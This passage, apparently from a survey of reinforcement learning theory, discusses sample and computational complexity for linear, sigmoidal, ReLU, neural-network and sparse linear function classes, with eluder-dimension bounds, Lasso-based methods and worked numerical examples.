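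The argument for freezing fails when transitions are random. One episode shows only one of the paths that can follow an action. Other paths may pass through states the learner has not yet covered, where its choices will still change, so a recorded total can become outdated.

### Hardness results and open cases

Lower bounds on computing time are known for weaker assumptions. In 2022, Kane and colleagues proved a quasi-polynomial lower bound for linear Q* and V*. Golowich and Moitra write that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn from a linear Q* alone unless NP = RP. That equality would mean that randomized algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

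Karimi and Tan prove NP-hardness under conditions closer to those in this section, with linear Q-functions guaranteed only for greedy policies. Their proof encodes a logical formula as an environment, so that finding a good policy amounts to satisfying almost as many of the formula's clauses as possible. If every policy has a linear Q-function, however, a planner with random access can find a near-optimal policy in polynomial time.

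This does not settle the case of completeness. If the class is complete, the policies that are greedy with respect to its members also have linear Q-functions, provided the learner breaks ties suitably, but completeness restricts the environment further. For example, the third set-up in the first table has linear Q-functions for every policy but isn't complete.

For online learning with noisy rewards, the position is as follows.

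| Assumption | Polynomially many samples | Polynomial computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear MDP | Yes | Yes |
| Completeness | Yes | Yes for a fixed number of actions, or for deterministic transitions; otherwise open |
| Every policy linear | Yes | Yes for deterministic transitions; otherwise open |
| Q* and V* linear | Yes | No, under standard complexity assumptions |

Both open cases involve random transitions. Under Bellman completeness with a large number of actions, no one has found a polynomial-time algorithm or proved that the problem is hard. When every policy has a linear Q-function, no one knows how to keep old data valid without returning to the states where they were collected.

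## Sigmoidal and other nonlinear classes

A weighted sum of features can take any value, so it is poorly suited to modeling a probability. If the only reward in an episode is 1 for success at the end, Q* is the probability of success, but a linear fit might predict 1.3 for one action and −0.2 for another. The sigmoid class from Wen and Van Roy's list keeps predictions between 0 and 1 by applying $\psi(z)=e^z/(1+e^z)$ to a weighted sum z of d features, with separate weights for each period.

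The sigmoid maps a score of 0 to ½, 2 to 0.88 and −2 to 0.12. Statisticians use the term generalized linear model for a class that applies a known increasing function, called the link, to a weighted sum.

### Inverting the sigmoid

Without noise, the sigmoid makes learning no harder. A learner that knows a value q exactly can recover the score ln(q/(1 − q)), so a value of 0.9 means a score of about 2.2. Each known value gives one linear equation in the weights, just as with linear features. The eluder dimension is again at most dH, which limits OCP to dH suboptimal episodes. Since no episode can lose more than 1, the regret is also at most dH.

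OCP can also solve its linear programs for the scores and apply the sigmoid afterwards, because constraints that bound a value also bound its score, and the highest score gives the highest value.

A sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1. In a deterministic system where every episode either succeeds or fails, Q* takes only those two values, so it lies outside the class. The noiseless guarantee applies to graded outcomes, such as a final mark of 0.7. A success probability strictly between 0 and 1 requires randomness, which increases the number of samples needed to learn with the sigmoid class.

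### Flat tails

The sigmoid ψ(z) is steepest at a score of z = 0 and almost flat when |z| is large. Its slope, ψ(z)(1 − ψ(z)), is also the variance of a binary outcome that succeeds with probability ψ(z). After n outcomes, the estimated probability is off by about √(slope/n), and dividing by the slope gives a score error of about 1/√(n · slope). Estimating the score to within about 1 therefore takes roughly 1/slope outcomes.

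| Score | Success probability | Slope | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.0177 | 57 |
| 8 | 0.99966 | 0.000335 | 2,983 |

An error in a large score barely changes that action's value, but the same weights also determine the values of other actions. For example, two candidate sets of weights might give one action scores of 7 and 9, so its values would be almost identical, at 0.9991 and 0.9999. The same two candidates might give another action scores of −1 and 1, so its values would be 0.27 and 0.73. Data on the first action would do little to distinguish the candidates.

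The curvature constant κ measures how flat the sigmoid gets at its flattest point. Suppose all scores lie between −S and S, where S is now the score bound, not the number of states. Then κ can be any number that is at least 1/slope throughout that range. Bakhtiari and Ayoub use κ = 3e^S, which is about 8,900 at S = 8. The smallest valid κ at S = 8 is about 2,983, but it grows at the same exponential rate, so under either choice, doubling S from 8 to 16 multiplies κ by about 3,000.

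### Log loss and squared loss

A learner has to decide how strongly each outcome counts against a candidate. If the candidate predicted p and the outcome was y, squared loss charges (y − p)², while log loss charges

$$-y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p).$$

Squared loss depends only on the distance between prediction and outcome. Suppose an action fails with probability 0.001 and a candidate predicts 0.01. On average, the candidate's squared loss exceeds that of the correct prediction by 0.000081. The excess would be the same if the true probability were 0.5 and the prediction 0.509. Yet the first error is much easier to detect, because the outcome varies less when failure is rare. Log loss reflects this difference, with an average excess of 0.0067 in the first case and 0.00016 in the second.

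The choice between squared loss and log loss affects which regret bounds are achievable. Suppose each round of an N-round bandit has a cost between 0 and 1, and the best action has average cost c*. A small-cost bound, also called a first-order bound, has a leading term proportional to √(c*N), so regret is low when c* is small. Bakhtiari and Ayoub cite a proof by Foster and Krishnamurthy that methods based on squared loss cannot achieve such bounds in general. Methods based on log loss can, because the average excess log loss of a candidate that predicts p when the truth is q is at least a constant times (p − q)²/(p + q), which gives extra weight to errors when p and q are near zero.

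Log loss is also easier to minimize. With a sigmoid, it is convex in the weights, so standard methods find the best fit, whereas squared loss can have several separate minima.

### How large the eluder dimension must be

Log loss alone is not enough if the analysis relies on the ordinary eluder dimension. The known upper bound for generalized linear models, which Li and colleagues restate, is of order

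$$d\Big(\frac{\text{largest slope}}{\text{smallest slope}}\Big)^2$$

up to a logarithm. For scores up to 8, the squared ratio is about 556,000. Li and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, whether the factor was necessary remained an open question.

Bakhtiari and Ayoub show that exponential growth in S is unavoidable. They apply the eluder dimension to excess losses, meaning the extra log loss a candidate incurs on average compared with the true function. An action is ε-independent of earlier ones if some candidate's excess losses on the earlier actions add up to at most ε but its excess loss on the new action is larger than ε. For sigmoids with S ≥ 4 and ε ≤ ⅛, they construct a class whose dimension is at least

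$$\frac{d-1}{4b}\exp\Big\{\min\Big(\frac{b}{16},\;\frac{(\ln\tilde\kappa)^2}{8S+4\ln\tilde\kappa}\Big)\Big\},$$

where b is the smaller of ⌊S⌋ and d − 1, and κ̃ is half the ratio of the slope at 0 to the slope at S/2.

The construction again uses exponentially many nearly orthogonal vectors, one for each action. The true function gives every action a score of −S/2, so all the values are close to zero. Each wrong candidate raises one action's score to 0, which makes its value ½, and changes the other scores only slightly. These slight changes barely affect the values because the sigmoid is nearly flat in its tail. The candidates therefore behave much like the indicator functions from earlier sections.

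The constants matter when S is moderate. At S = 8 and with at least nine features, the formula gives about 0.033(d − 1), which is less than 1 for 20 features. It can exceed d, the value for linear functions in one period, only with at least 97 features, and it first does so when S is between about 246 and 290, depending on the number of features. At S = 290, κ has 127 digits. Bakhtiari and Ayoub also state a simplified version with exponent b/4300, which exceeds d only when S and d are both above roughly 52,700.

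The theorem rules out any general proof that the global dimension is polynomial in S, but it doesn't show that a class with S = 8 is harder than a linear one. At S = 8, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of millions.

A small-cost bound would still lose its advantage if the dimension grew exponentially in S. When the best action has a score near −S, its cost c* is about e^(−S), which should make the regret tiny, but a dimension of order e^S in the leading term cancels this gain.

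### The localised eluder dimension

The localised dimension addresses this by counting independent actions only at small scales, between ε and a cap σ. Its definition is otherwise the same. Bakhtiari and Ayoub set σ = 1/(4κ), which is about 1/36,000 at S = 8, and show that this removes the dependence on κ.

The argument starts from the fact that the excess log loss equals half the squared gap between the candidate's score and the true score, multiplied by the sigmoid's slope at some score in between. The slope is at least 1/κ, so an excess loss of at most σ means the gap is less than 1. Changing the score by 1 changes the slope by a factor of at most e. So if each action's features are multiplied by the square root of its slope, the excess loss near the truth is, up to a constant factor, the squared difference between two linear functions.

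The argument also holds for a candidate far from the truth. Because log loss is convex, the proof can move the candidate's weights toward the true ones until its excess loss on the new action falls to the chosen scale. This move also reduces its losses on the earlier actions. The localised dimension is therefore at most of order d log(1 + S²/ε), as for a linear class.

The learner still makes larger errors at first, but the counting argument from the noisy bandit case limits how many. The number of rounds with excess loss above σ is proportional to 1/σ, and hence to κ, and grows only logarithmically with N. As a result, κ appears in an additive term instead of multiplying √N.

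The algorithm, ℓ-UCB, keeps every candidate whose total log loss is close to that of the best fit, and takes the action with the lowest cost that any of them predicts. For sigmoids, its regret is of order

$$d\sqrt{S\,c^\star N}+d^2S^2e^S$$

up to logarithms. Apart from the factor √S and logarithms, the first term matches a lower bound by Abeille and colleagues when c* is small. The second term is large. With 20 features, S = 8 and c* near e^(−8), it is about 76 million before constants, and the first term doesn't catch up until about 5 × 10¹⁵ rounds.

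Earlier methods for bandits with success-or-failure outcomes had already moved κ out of the leading term. Faury and colleagues used a warm-up phase, in which the learner tries a well-chosen set of actions until all the remaining candidates are close to the truth. *A Simple, Optimal and Efficient Algorithm for Online Exp-Concave Optimization* (2025) describes a later method with regret of order $d\sqrt N\log N+\kappa(d\log N)^2$ that uses constant memory and constant time per round. The localised analysis needs no warm-up, and it holds for any costs between 0 and 1 whose averages follow the sigmoid. Avoiding a warm-up matters more in reinforcement learning, where an online learner cannot go straight to the states and actions that a warm-up would require.

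Flatness can even help a learner that is already close to the best action, because errors there reduce the reward only slightly. For outcomes with more than two possibilities, *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (2025) therefore separates κ from κ*, the curvature at the optimum, and κ* can improve the regret in the long run. For a learner judged only on the action it finally recommends, *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) proves a lower bound and gives an algorithm that matches it up to logarithmic factors. The global κ cancels out of the leading term.

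### Sigmoids over many periods

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Optimism in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Linear Function Approximation*, extended LSVI-UCB to generalized linear functions. Their version fits the weights by least squares with the link inside the squared error, then adds the usual bonus to the fitted value and caps the result at 1. If the total reward of an episode is at most 1, the regret is of order

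$$H\sqrt{d^3N}$$

up to logarithms and factors that depend on the link. One of those factors is the ratio of the largest slope to the smallest. Wang and colleagues limit scores to the range from −1 to 1, where the ratio for a sigmoid is only 1.27. To cover scores up to 8, the link would have to be ψ(8z), with a ratio of 746. This number multiplies the leading term, so the guarantee takes about 556,000 times as many episodes to reach a given average regret.

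The method also needs an assumption called optimistic closure. If we add any bonus of the form the algorithm uses to any function in the class and cap the sum at 1, the Bellman backup of the result must belong to the class. This is stronger than completeness, which covers only functions without a bonus.

For linear functions, optimistic closure is strictly weaker than the linear MDP assumption. Wang and colleagues show this with a two-period example in which a first-period action with features (α, 1 − α) always leads to a state whose actions have features αx, for a fixed short vector x. Both the linear estimate and the bonus at the later state are proportional to α, so the backup is linear. But in a linear MDP, the action with α = ½ would have to lead at random to one of the two states reached with α = 0 and α = 1, and in this example it always leads to a third state.

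Sigmoids make closure harder to satisfy, because the score of an average value generally differs from the average of the scores. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0.1 or a state worth 0.5. The action is worth 0.3, which corresponds to a score of −0.85, but the two states' scores average −1.10. Transitions that mix states in proportion to the features keep a linear class closed, but generally not a sigmoid class. Tables are an exception, since a separate weight for every entry can represent any value strictly between 0 and 1.

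Bakhtiari and Ayoub's method for many periods, ℓ-GOLF, is GOLF with a choice of loss. It too can use an auxiliary class for the backups, so the class for Q* can consist of sigmoids even if their backups do not. If c* is the lowest expected total cost of an episode and costs add up to at most 1, the leading term of the regret is of order

$$\sqrt{H\,c^\star N\,\Gamma},$$

where Γ is roughly the localised dimension, summed over periods, multiplied by the logarithm of a covering number. Earlier small-cost bounds for reinforcement learning used a global dimension, which put κ into the leading term for sigmoids.

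Bakhtiari and Ayoub calculate the localised dimension for sigmoids only in bandits, so the improvement is less concrete in reinforcement learning, where the dimension concerns excess losses averaged over the states that a policy visits. If this dimension were also about d in each period, the leading term would be about dH√(Sc*N). The algorithm also has the same computational difficulties as GOLF.

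### When the slope is exactly zero

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) is completely flat wherever its weighted sum is negative, so no finite κ exists. Dong, Yang and Ma (2021), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the large eluder dimension of such units reflects a problem that is hard for every algorithm. For a bandit whose noiseless reward is a single ReLU of d inputs, the eluder dimension at scale ε is at least of order $\varepsilon^{-(d-1)}$, and every algorithm needs on the order of

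$$\varepsilon^{-(d-2)}$$

samples in the worst case. With 20 inputs and ε = 0.1, this is 10¹⁸. A learner that sees only zeros gets almost no information about where the reward is.

Dong and colleagues point out that the number of samples is only polynomial in d when the link is strictly increasing and has bounded derivatives. The sigmoid is such a link, but its slope is exponentially small in the tails, so it resembles a ReLU when there is noise and the range of scores is large.

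Optimism can require more samples than necessary. Dong and colleagues consider a reward that is linear in the action and a learner whose hypothesis class is two-layer neural networks with d units. A learner that knew the reward was linear could find the weights from d noiseless observations, but an optimistic learner with the larger class needs exponentially many, because some network can fit all the observations so far and still predict a high reward in an unexplored direction.

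"Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning" sets the more modest goal of finding an approximate local maximum, an action that no small change would noticeably improve. Its algorithm, ViOlin, learns to predict the reward and its gradient and curvature, and repeatedly takes the action with the highest predicted reward, averaged over candidate models. It checks these predictions by trying nearby actions and comparing their rewards. If the current action is not a local maximum and the model predicts the gradient and curvature there well, maximizing the predicted reward leads to a better action.

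The method needs on the order of $R\,\varepsilon^{-8}$ samples, where $R$ comes from the sequential Rademacher complexity of the prediction task. This complexity measures how well the class can fit random signs while an adversary chooses the inputs one by one. For two-layer networks with bounded weights and smooth units, $R$ grows only polylogarithmically with $d$. The method requires noiseless rewards because it estimates gradients from tiny differences between them.

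A local maximum can be useless. For example, every action on the flat part of a ReLU is a local maximum with zero reward. For strictly increasing link functions, and for some networks that are concave in the action, every local maximum is global, so the guarantee also covers the best action.

### Small dimension without a generalized linear form

The parities discussed earlier have a small eluder dimension but need exponentially many features as a generalized linear model. Li and colleagues also prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large if the eluder dimension counts only disagreements with one fixed function. For m inputs, some class of two-valued functions has dimension 4 under this definition, but writing it in generalized linear form takes a number of features that grows at least like $m^{1/9}/\log m$. They prove that such a class exists by counting matrices, but do not construct one.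 They conjecture that the gap can still be arbitrarily large when the reference function is not fixed.

Li concludes that guarantees based on the eluder dimension extend well beyond linear and generalized linear problems. This is mathematically correct, but parities and classes whose existence is known only from a counting argument are very different from the functions that practitioners use.

### What is provable for neural networks

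Positive results for neural networks recover the weights directly instead of bounding the eluder dimension. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Going Beyond Linear RL*, study networks with one hidden layer of k ReLU units, each acting on a weighted sum of d features. Their learner can query any state and action in a simulator. If transitions are deterministic, it proceeds as follows:

1. Starting with the last period, it draws random feature vectors from a normal distribution and finds states and actions that have them.
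2. It takes each of these actions in the simulator, then follows the policy it has already learned for the later periods. The total reward is the exact value of Q*.
3. It makes a rough estimate of the network's weights from averages of the data, then refines the estimate by gradient descent until it is exact.
4. It uses the recovered network to choose actions in that period, and moves one period earlier.

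This is consistent with the hardness result for a single ReLU, where an offset can confine the reward to a small region. The networks of Huang and colleagues have no offsets, so each unit is active for half of all directions, and random inputs reveal it quickly.

They also treat networks of k units that each apply a polynomial of degree p, which they call polynomials of rank k. A linear method would use every product of up to p of the d features as a new feature, and would need on the order of $d^p$ samples. Their method, which also works online, needs a number of samples proportional to the number of weights, dk. With 20 features, three units and degree 5, $d^p$ is 3.2 million and dk is 60, leaving out constants and the horizon.

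| Class | Access and transitions | Assumption | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial units | Online, deterministic | Realizable | Order dk |
| ReLU units | Simulator, deterministic | Realizable | Polynomial in d, exponential in k |
| ReLU units | Simulator | Realizable, with an action gap | Polynomial in d and k |
| ReLU units | Simulator, random | Complete, or every policy's Q-function in the class | Polynomial in d and k, times 1/ε² |

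The results for ReLU units require strong conditions. The network can have no more units than features, and its weight vectors must not be too close to linearly dependent. The feature vectors must also fill a large ball, so that almost every random vector the learner draws is the feature vector of some state and action. A finite set of states and actions can't satisfy this last condition, and in a continuous problem the learner still has to find a state and action with the required features.

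## Sparse linear classes

A designer who doesn't know which features matter can simply list every feature that might. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2023), in *Exploring and Learning in Sparse Linear MDPs without Computationally Intractable Oracles*, call this the "kitchen-sink approach". With an ordinary span of features it is expensive, because every extra feature adds a weight to learn. The sparse class assumes that most of the weights are zero. In each period t, a candidate has the form

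$$Q_t(x,a)=\phi_t(x,a)\cdot\theta_t,\qquad\text{where at most } s \text{ of the } d \text{ entries of } \theta_t \text{ are nonzero.}$$

The learner knows the features and the number s, but not the support, which is the set of features with nonzero weights. With d = 1,000 and s = 5, there are about 8.3 × 10¹² possible supports.

### Twice the sparsity is enough without noise

If the learner knew the support, meaning which s weights can be nonzero, it could solve for those weights from s well-chosen exact values. Finding the support takes up to s more values. Suppose s = 1 and a state-action pair with features (2, 3, 6) has value 6. The only nonzero weight is then 3 on the first feature, 2 on the second or 1 on the third. A pair with features (1, 1, 1) would have value 3, 2 or 1 respectively, so its value identifies both the weight and its feature.

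Wen and Van Roy prove the general case by looking at differences. Two candidates agree at a state-action pair if the difference w of their weight vectors is orthogonal to the pair's features. Each weight vector has at most s nonzero entries, so w has at most 2s. Conversely, any vector with at most 2s nonzero entries is the difference of two s-sparse ones. A new pair z is therefore independent of $z_1,\dots,z_n$ exactly when some such w satisfies

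$$\phi_t(z_i)\cdot w=0\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad \phi_t(z)\cdot w\neq0.$$

Suppose the feature matrix has a row for each state-action pair and a column for each feature, and every 2s × 2s submatrix is invertible. After any 2s pairs, w must satisfy 2s equations in at most 2s unknowns, and the only solution is w = 0, so candidates that agree on those pairs agree everywhere. The eluder dimension is therefore 2s per period, and OCP acts suboptimally in at most 2sH episodes. With 1,000 features, s = 5 and H = 20, the limit is 200 episodes, compared with 20,000 for the full span.

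The bound contains neither d nor log d, which is possible only because the learner reads values exactly. Identifying one support among 8.3 × 10¹² takes about 43 bits of information. A single exact real number can carry all 43, while a noisy success-or-failure outcome carries at most one bit.

### When the rank condition fails

Features drawn independently from a normal distribution satisfy the rank condition with probability one, but many natural features don't. If there are at least 2s state-action pairs, the condition fails whenever a pair has 2s or more features equal to zero, because a matrix with a row of zeros is not invertible. In the example, at least 991 of the 1,000 features must be nonzero at every state-action pair, which excludes features that detect a particular situation and are zero elsewhere.

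The extreme case is one-hot features, where each of d state-action pairs has its own feature. With s = 1, each candidate is nonzero at no more than one pair. A learner that has seen zeros at d − 1 pairs still can't tell whether the value at the last pair is zero, so the dimension is again d. These candidates are multiples of the indicator functions discussed earlier, so the difficulty is not specific to OCP.

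Wen and Van Roy also give the exact dimension for any feature matrix. It is the length of the longest sequence of feature vectors in which each vector is linearly independent of the earlier ones on some set of 2s coordinates. This length never exceeds d, so assuming sparsity can't worsen the bound. The dimension can also fall between the extremes. Suppose a robot works in ten rooms, each with 100 random features that are zero in all the others. Data from one room then gives no information about the weights that matter in another, and each room adds 2s to the dimension.

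| Features, with d = 1,000 and s = 5 | Dimension per period | Bound for 20 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Independent normal draws | 10 | 200 |
| Ten rooms with 100 features each | 100 | 2,000 |
| One feature per state-action pair | 1,000 | 20,000 |

The computational problem mentioned earlier remains, since a direct search starts with all 8.3 × 10¹² supports, and doubling the number of features multiplies that number by about 32. Golowich and colleagues cite evidence that even fitting the best s-sparse function to a fixed data set takes time of order $d^{\Omega(s)}$, so a much faster exact search is unlikely.

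### Sparse linear MDPs

For noisy systems, theorists have mostly studied sparse linear MDPs, where only s of the d features affect the rewards and transition probabilities. LSVI-UCB works on them but doesn't use the sparsity. With 1,000 features and 20 periods, its regret bound falls below the trivial bound of HN only after about 4 × 10¹¹ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The Lasso, a standard tool for sparse problems, is least squares with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty pushes most of the estimated weights to zero or close to it. The number of samples needed then grows only with the logarithm of d, but recovering the weights themselves also requires well-conditioned data, meaning that any error in the weights that matters also produces an error in the predictions. For example, if two features are always equal in the data, no method can determine which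 of them carries the weight. This ambiguity is harmless until the learner changes its policy and reaches states where the two features differ.

A learner that plays well mostly repeats the same good actions, so its data are poorly conditioned. Hao, Lattimore and colleagues (2020), in *Online Sparse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is already a problem in a bandit, where the worst-case regret is of order √(sdN). In a bandit, a learner that knows the features can calculate in advance which mixture of actions gives the best-conditioned data, but in a problem with several periods it would also need to know the transitions.

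### A hard problem with many actions

Hao and colleagues build an environment around this difficulty. Each episode starts with a choice among d actions. One hidden action leads to an informative state, and the others lead to an uninformative one. In either state, the learner takes a second action, which leads to a good state that gives a reward of 1 in every remaining period or to a bad state that gives no reward. The probability of reaching the good state is a sparse linear function of the second action's features.

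In the informative state, every action has a value of +1 or −1 for each of the features in question, so every outcome carries information about all the weights, and random actions produce well-conditioned data. In the uninformative state, each action has only s − 1 nonzero features, so with d = 1,000 and s = 5 it tests four features at a time. Suppose the learner wants to rule out that another four features also have weight. Whatever actions it chooses, it will test features from some set of four only about 16 times in 1,000 episodes. In the proof, each such test shifts a probability by 1/20, which takes on the order of a hundred observations to detect.

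The alternative is to find the informative state, but the first choice is the one-hot problem again, with d unrelated actions. When N = d, the regret is therefore at least

$$\frac{Hd}{128},$$

which is linear in the number of episodes. (Hao and colleagues state the bound for every N up to d. Regret can't exceed HN, so it can hold only from N = d/128 onward.)

They present this as proof that the existence of a good exploratory policy is not enough. Such a policy takes the hidden action and then acts at random. In the construction as written, this policy covers the features that govern the second action. It can't cover the d features that tell the first actions apart equally well, because a policy uses one of those only by taking the corresponding action. This detail doesn't affect the main difficulty, which is that the learner needs good data to find the policy that collects good data.

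### If someone supplies the exploratory policy

Hao and colleagues show that a learner given a suitable exploratory policy can avoid any polynomial dependence on d. Their algorithm, Lasso fitted-Q-iteration, runs this policy for $N_1$ episodes and divides the data into H parts, one per period. It then works backward from the last period, using the Lasso to fit each period's values to the backup of the next period's values. In the remaining episodes, it takes the action with the highest fitted value.

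Each exploratory episode can lose up to H. Each later episode loses about $sH^3/\sqrt{N_1}$, leaving out logarithms and a factor for the conditioning of the data. The total is smallest when $N_1$ is about $s^{2/3}H^{4/3}N^{2/3}$, and the regret is then of order

$$H^{7/3}s^{2/3}N^{2/3}.$$

The theorem itself has $H^{4/3}$, but the last step of the proof gives the power 7/3, since the exploration phase alone can cost $HN_1$.

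With s = 5 and H = 20, this expression falls below HN after four million episodes, and it depends only logarithmically on d. However, the constants are so large that with 1,000 features, perfectly conditioned data and a 10% chance of failure, the prescribed exploration phase is longer than the whole run until N reaches about 10¹¹.

### Why the number of actions matters

The hard environment has d actions in its first state and $2^{d-1}$ in its informative state. When there are few actions, sparse linear MDPs are much easier, and no one has to supply an exploratory policy. Golowich and colleagues note that the Bellman rank is then at most s, so methods in the style of OLIVE need only about

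$$\frac{H^6A^2s^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, up to logarithms. These methods search through all the supports. The algorithm of Golowich and colleagues, POEM, avoids the search. It finds a policy within ε of optimal after a number of episodes polynomial in s, A, H, 1/ε and log d, in time polynomial in d and the other quantities. It needs no assumption about conditioning, only bounds on the sizes of the features and weights.

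The one-period case shows how A enters. Let C be a bound on the sum of the absolute weights, for example 5 if five weights are at most 1 each. The learner plays uniformly random actions for N episodes and fits the rewards with the Lasso. The average squared prediction error is then at most about $C^2\sqrt{\log d/N}$, even if the data are badly conditioned, because the learner needs accurate predictions and not the correct weights. Random play takes each action a fraction 1/A of the time, so under any other policy the error is at most A times as large. To come within ε of optimal, the learner needs about

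$$\frac{C^4A^2\log d}{\varepsilon^4}$$

episodes. Going from a thousand features to a million only doubles this number, but going from ten actions to a thousand multiplies it by 10,000. The results of Golowich and colleagues and of Hao and colleagues are therefore consistent: in the hard environment A is at least d, and a bound polynomial in A promises nothing.

Splitting the first choice among 1,000 actions into ten yes-or-no choices would not produce a hard two-action environment with small s. The state would have to record the answers so far, and the transitions would need hundreds of relevant features to distinguish hundreds of partial paths.

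### Exploring with a policy cover

Exploring with random actions stops working over long horizons, as the chain in the introduction shows. LSVI-UCB with the Lasso in place of ridge regression would still explore all d directions, because its bonuses cover every feature when the s relevant ones are unknown. Golowich and colleagues explain why first selecting features with a fast method, then exploring with those features, doesn't help either. Such a method could plausibly return about s/ε features with an error of ε, but exploration multiplies the error by the number of features, which leaves an error of about s however small ε is.

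POEM instead builds a policy cover for each period. This is a set of policies whose average probability of reaching any state is at least a fixed fraction of the highest probability any policy can achieve. The fraction must not shrink as d grows.

Suppose first that the learner knows the transition probabilities $\phi_t(x,a)\cdot\mu_t(x')$. If no feature exceeds 1 in size, no policy can reach x′ with a probability above the sum of the absolute entries of $\mu_t(x')$. Call this sum the state's ceiling. Golowich and colleagues assume that the ceilings of all states add up to at most C. The cover then grows greedily:

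1. Find the policy that is most likely to land in a state not yet covered.
2. If that probability is below a threshold ξ, stop.
3. Otherwise, add the policy to the cover. Mark as covered every state that it reaches with a probability of at least ξ/(2C) times the state's ceiling, and repeat.

Each policy has probability at least ξ of landing in the uncovered set. States that remain uncovered account for at most ξ/2 of that probability, so the newly covered states account for at least ξ/2, and their ceilings add up to at least ξ/2. All the ceilings add up to at most C, so the procedure stops after at most 2C/ξ policies. For C = 5 and ξ = 0.1, the limit is 100 policies, regardless of the number of features or states.

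A real learner doesn't know $\mu_t$ and can't list all the states. POEM therefore replaces the transitions with an "emulator", a vector for each of a moderate number of sampled states. It finds these vectors by solving a convex program, which doesn't require identifying the support. The total size of the vectors must be at most C, they must not imply negative probabilities on the observed data, and they must predict the average features of the next state about as well as direct Lasso regressions do. Golowich and colleagues prove that a solution exists by showing that the true vectors, rescaled to correct for how the states were sampled, approximately meet these requirements.

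The greedy procedure, run on the emulator, misses some hard-to-reach states. If every state can be reached with probability not too far below its upper bound, adding one random action to each resulting policy gives a full cover for the following period. Without this assumption, the proof compares the environment with a sequence of truncated versions to keep errors from growing exponentially across periods. Once every period has a cover, the learner works backward through the periods, using the covers to collect data and the Lasso to choose actions.

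Golowich and colleagues apply the algorithm to environments where a shallow decision tree sorts observations into a few underlying states. Suppose a tree of depth three sorts 100-bit observations into eight states. With four actions, a suitable feature list has one entry for each action and each combination of three bit conditions. This gives about 5.3 million entries, of which only 32 matter. The number of episodes depends on the logarithm of the list's length, but the running time is polynomial in the length.

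### The doubly robust method

Kim, Iyengar and Zeevi (2023), in *A Doubly Robust Approach to Sparse Reinforcement Learning*, aim for regret of order $\sqrt N$ without being given an exploratory policy or the value of $s$. They assume the transition rules are the same in every period. Their learner mostly takes the action with the highest estimated value, and the probability that it takes any random actions in episode $n$ is at most $1/\sqrt n$.

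At each state the learner sees the outcome of only one action. The method fills in the others from a preliminary Lasso fit and then corrects the fit with the observed outcome. If Y(a) is the outcome of action a, $\hat Y(a)$ the filled-in value and ã a uniformly random action, the regression uses

$$\tilde Y(a)=\hat Y(a)+A\,\mathbf{1}\{\tilde a=a\}\big(Y(a)-\hat Y(a)\big).$$

Averaged over ã, this equals Y(a) even if the preliminary fit is wrong. The regression can then use the features of every action at each visited state, not just those of the action taken. Each fit also uses the data from all periods and episodes, whereas each fit in Lasso fitted-Q-iteration uses only 1/H of the data.

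Let σ measure how well-conditioned the data from uniformly random play are. Kim and colleagues give an upper bound on regret of order

$$\frac{sH\sqrt N}{\sigma}$$

up to logarithms and a term that grows only logarithmically with N. They also give a lower bound of the same order for environments with σ² ≥ s/d. When σ is smaller, their lower bound is of order H√(sdN), or HN if that is less.

The upper bound is hard to reconcile with earlier work. Hao and colleagues cite a lower bound of order $s^{1/3}N^{2/3}$ for sparse bandits with more features than rounds, even when a well-conditioned exploration distribution exists. If uniform play is such a distribution, σ is constant and the upper bound's √N growth would fall below that lower bound. Kim and colleagues say that their lower bound is the stronger one, but for constant σ, $N^{2/3}$ grows faster than √N. The method's resampling step may explain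 the conflict. The learner can compute $\tilde Y$ only if ã is the action it took, so it redraws both until they match. After a match, ã has the distribution of the learner's own actions and is no longer uniform, so the averaging property doesn't follow automatically.

Even if the guarantee holds as stated, it is useful only where random play already explores well. Kim and colleagues prove that if some exploratory policy exists, uniform play is at most a factor of $A^H$ worse conditioned. With ten actions and 20 periods, σ could be as small as 10⁻²⁰. The term that grows only logarithmically with N is of order H³s⁴/σ⁴, so the bound would stay above HN until N is well beyond 10⁸⁰. This dependence on σ also explains why the guarantee does not conflict with the example of Hao and colleagues, in which uniform play almost never finds the hidden first action.

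In simulations with eight relevant features, ten periods and 500 episodes, the method's regret stayed roughly flat as the number of features grew and was lower than that of Lasso fitted-Q-iteration. Kim and colleagues designed the test environment so that uniform play gives well-conditioned data, so these results concern feature selection more than exploration.

### Bonuses and sparsity

The same problem with bonuses arises in offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has only recorded data. Such a learner usually subtracts an uncertainty term from each estimate, where an optimistic learner would add one. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learner that doesn't know the support has to make this term so large that the usual guarantee becomes vacuous when there are more features than samples.

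Their solution is an actor-critic method, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it and, like ELEANOR, does without a separate uncertainty term for each state and action. If N is now the number of recorded episodes, the resulting policy is within about

$$\frac{H^2\sqrt{\kappa s}}{N^{1/4}}$$

of optimal, even when d exceeds N. The number κ measures how well the recordings cover the states and actions of one optimal policy. It considers only directions with at most 2s nonzero entries, which are the same differences between sparse vectors that determine the eluder dimension. Halving the error takes 16 times as many episodes, and an online learner would first have to find a policy that produces such recordings.

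## State aggregation when the true value function lies outside the class

Most of the guarantees so far require Q* to belong to the hypothesis class. A learner that divides positions and speeds into a grid rarely satisfies this, because the true values usually vary a little within each grid square. For such classes, Wen and Van Roy prove that OCP still performs nearly optimally in all but a limited number of episodes.

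### One value per cell

State aggregation here divides each period's state-action pairs into cells and assigns one value to each cell. With M cells in total over all periods, a candidate function is a list of M numbers, and the eluder dimension is M.

If the approximation error is δ, two state-action pairs in the same cell can differ in Q* by at most 2δ, because both lie within δ of the value that the best function in the class assigns to the cell. For example, if two pairs in the last period share a cell and give rewards of 0.50 and 0.52, the best shared value is 0.51, which is off by 0.01 for each.

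### Contradictory observations

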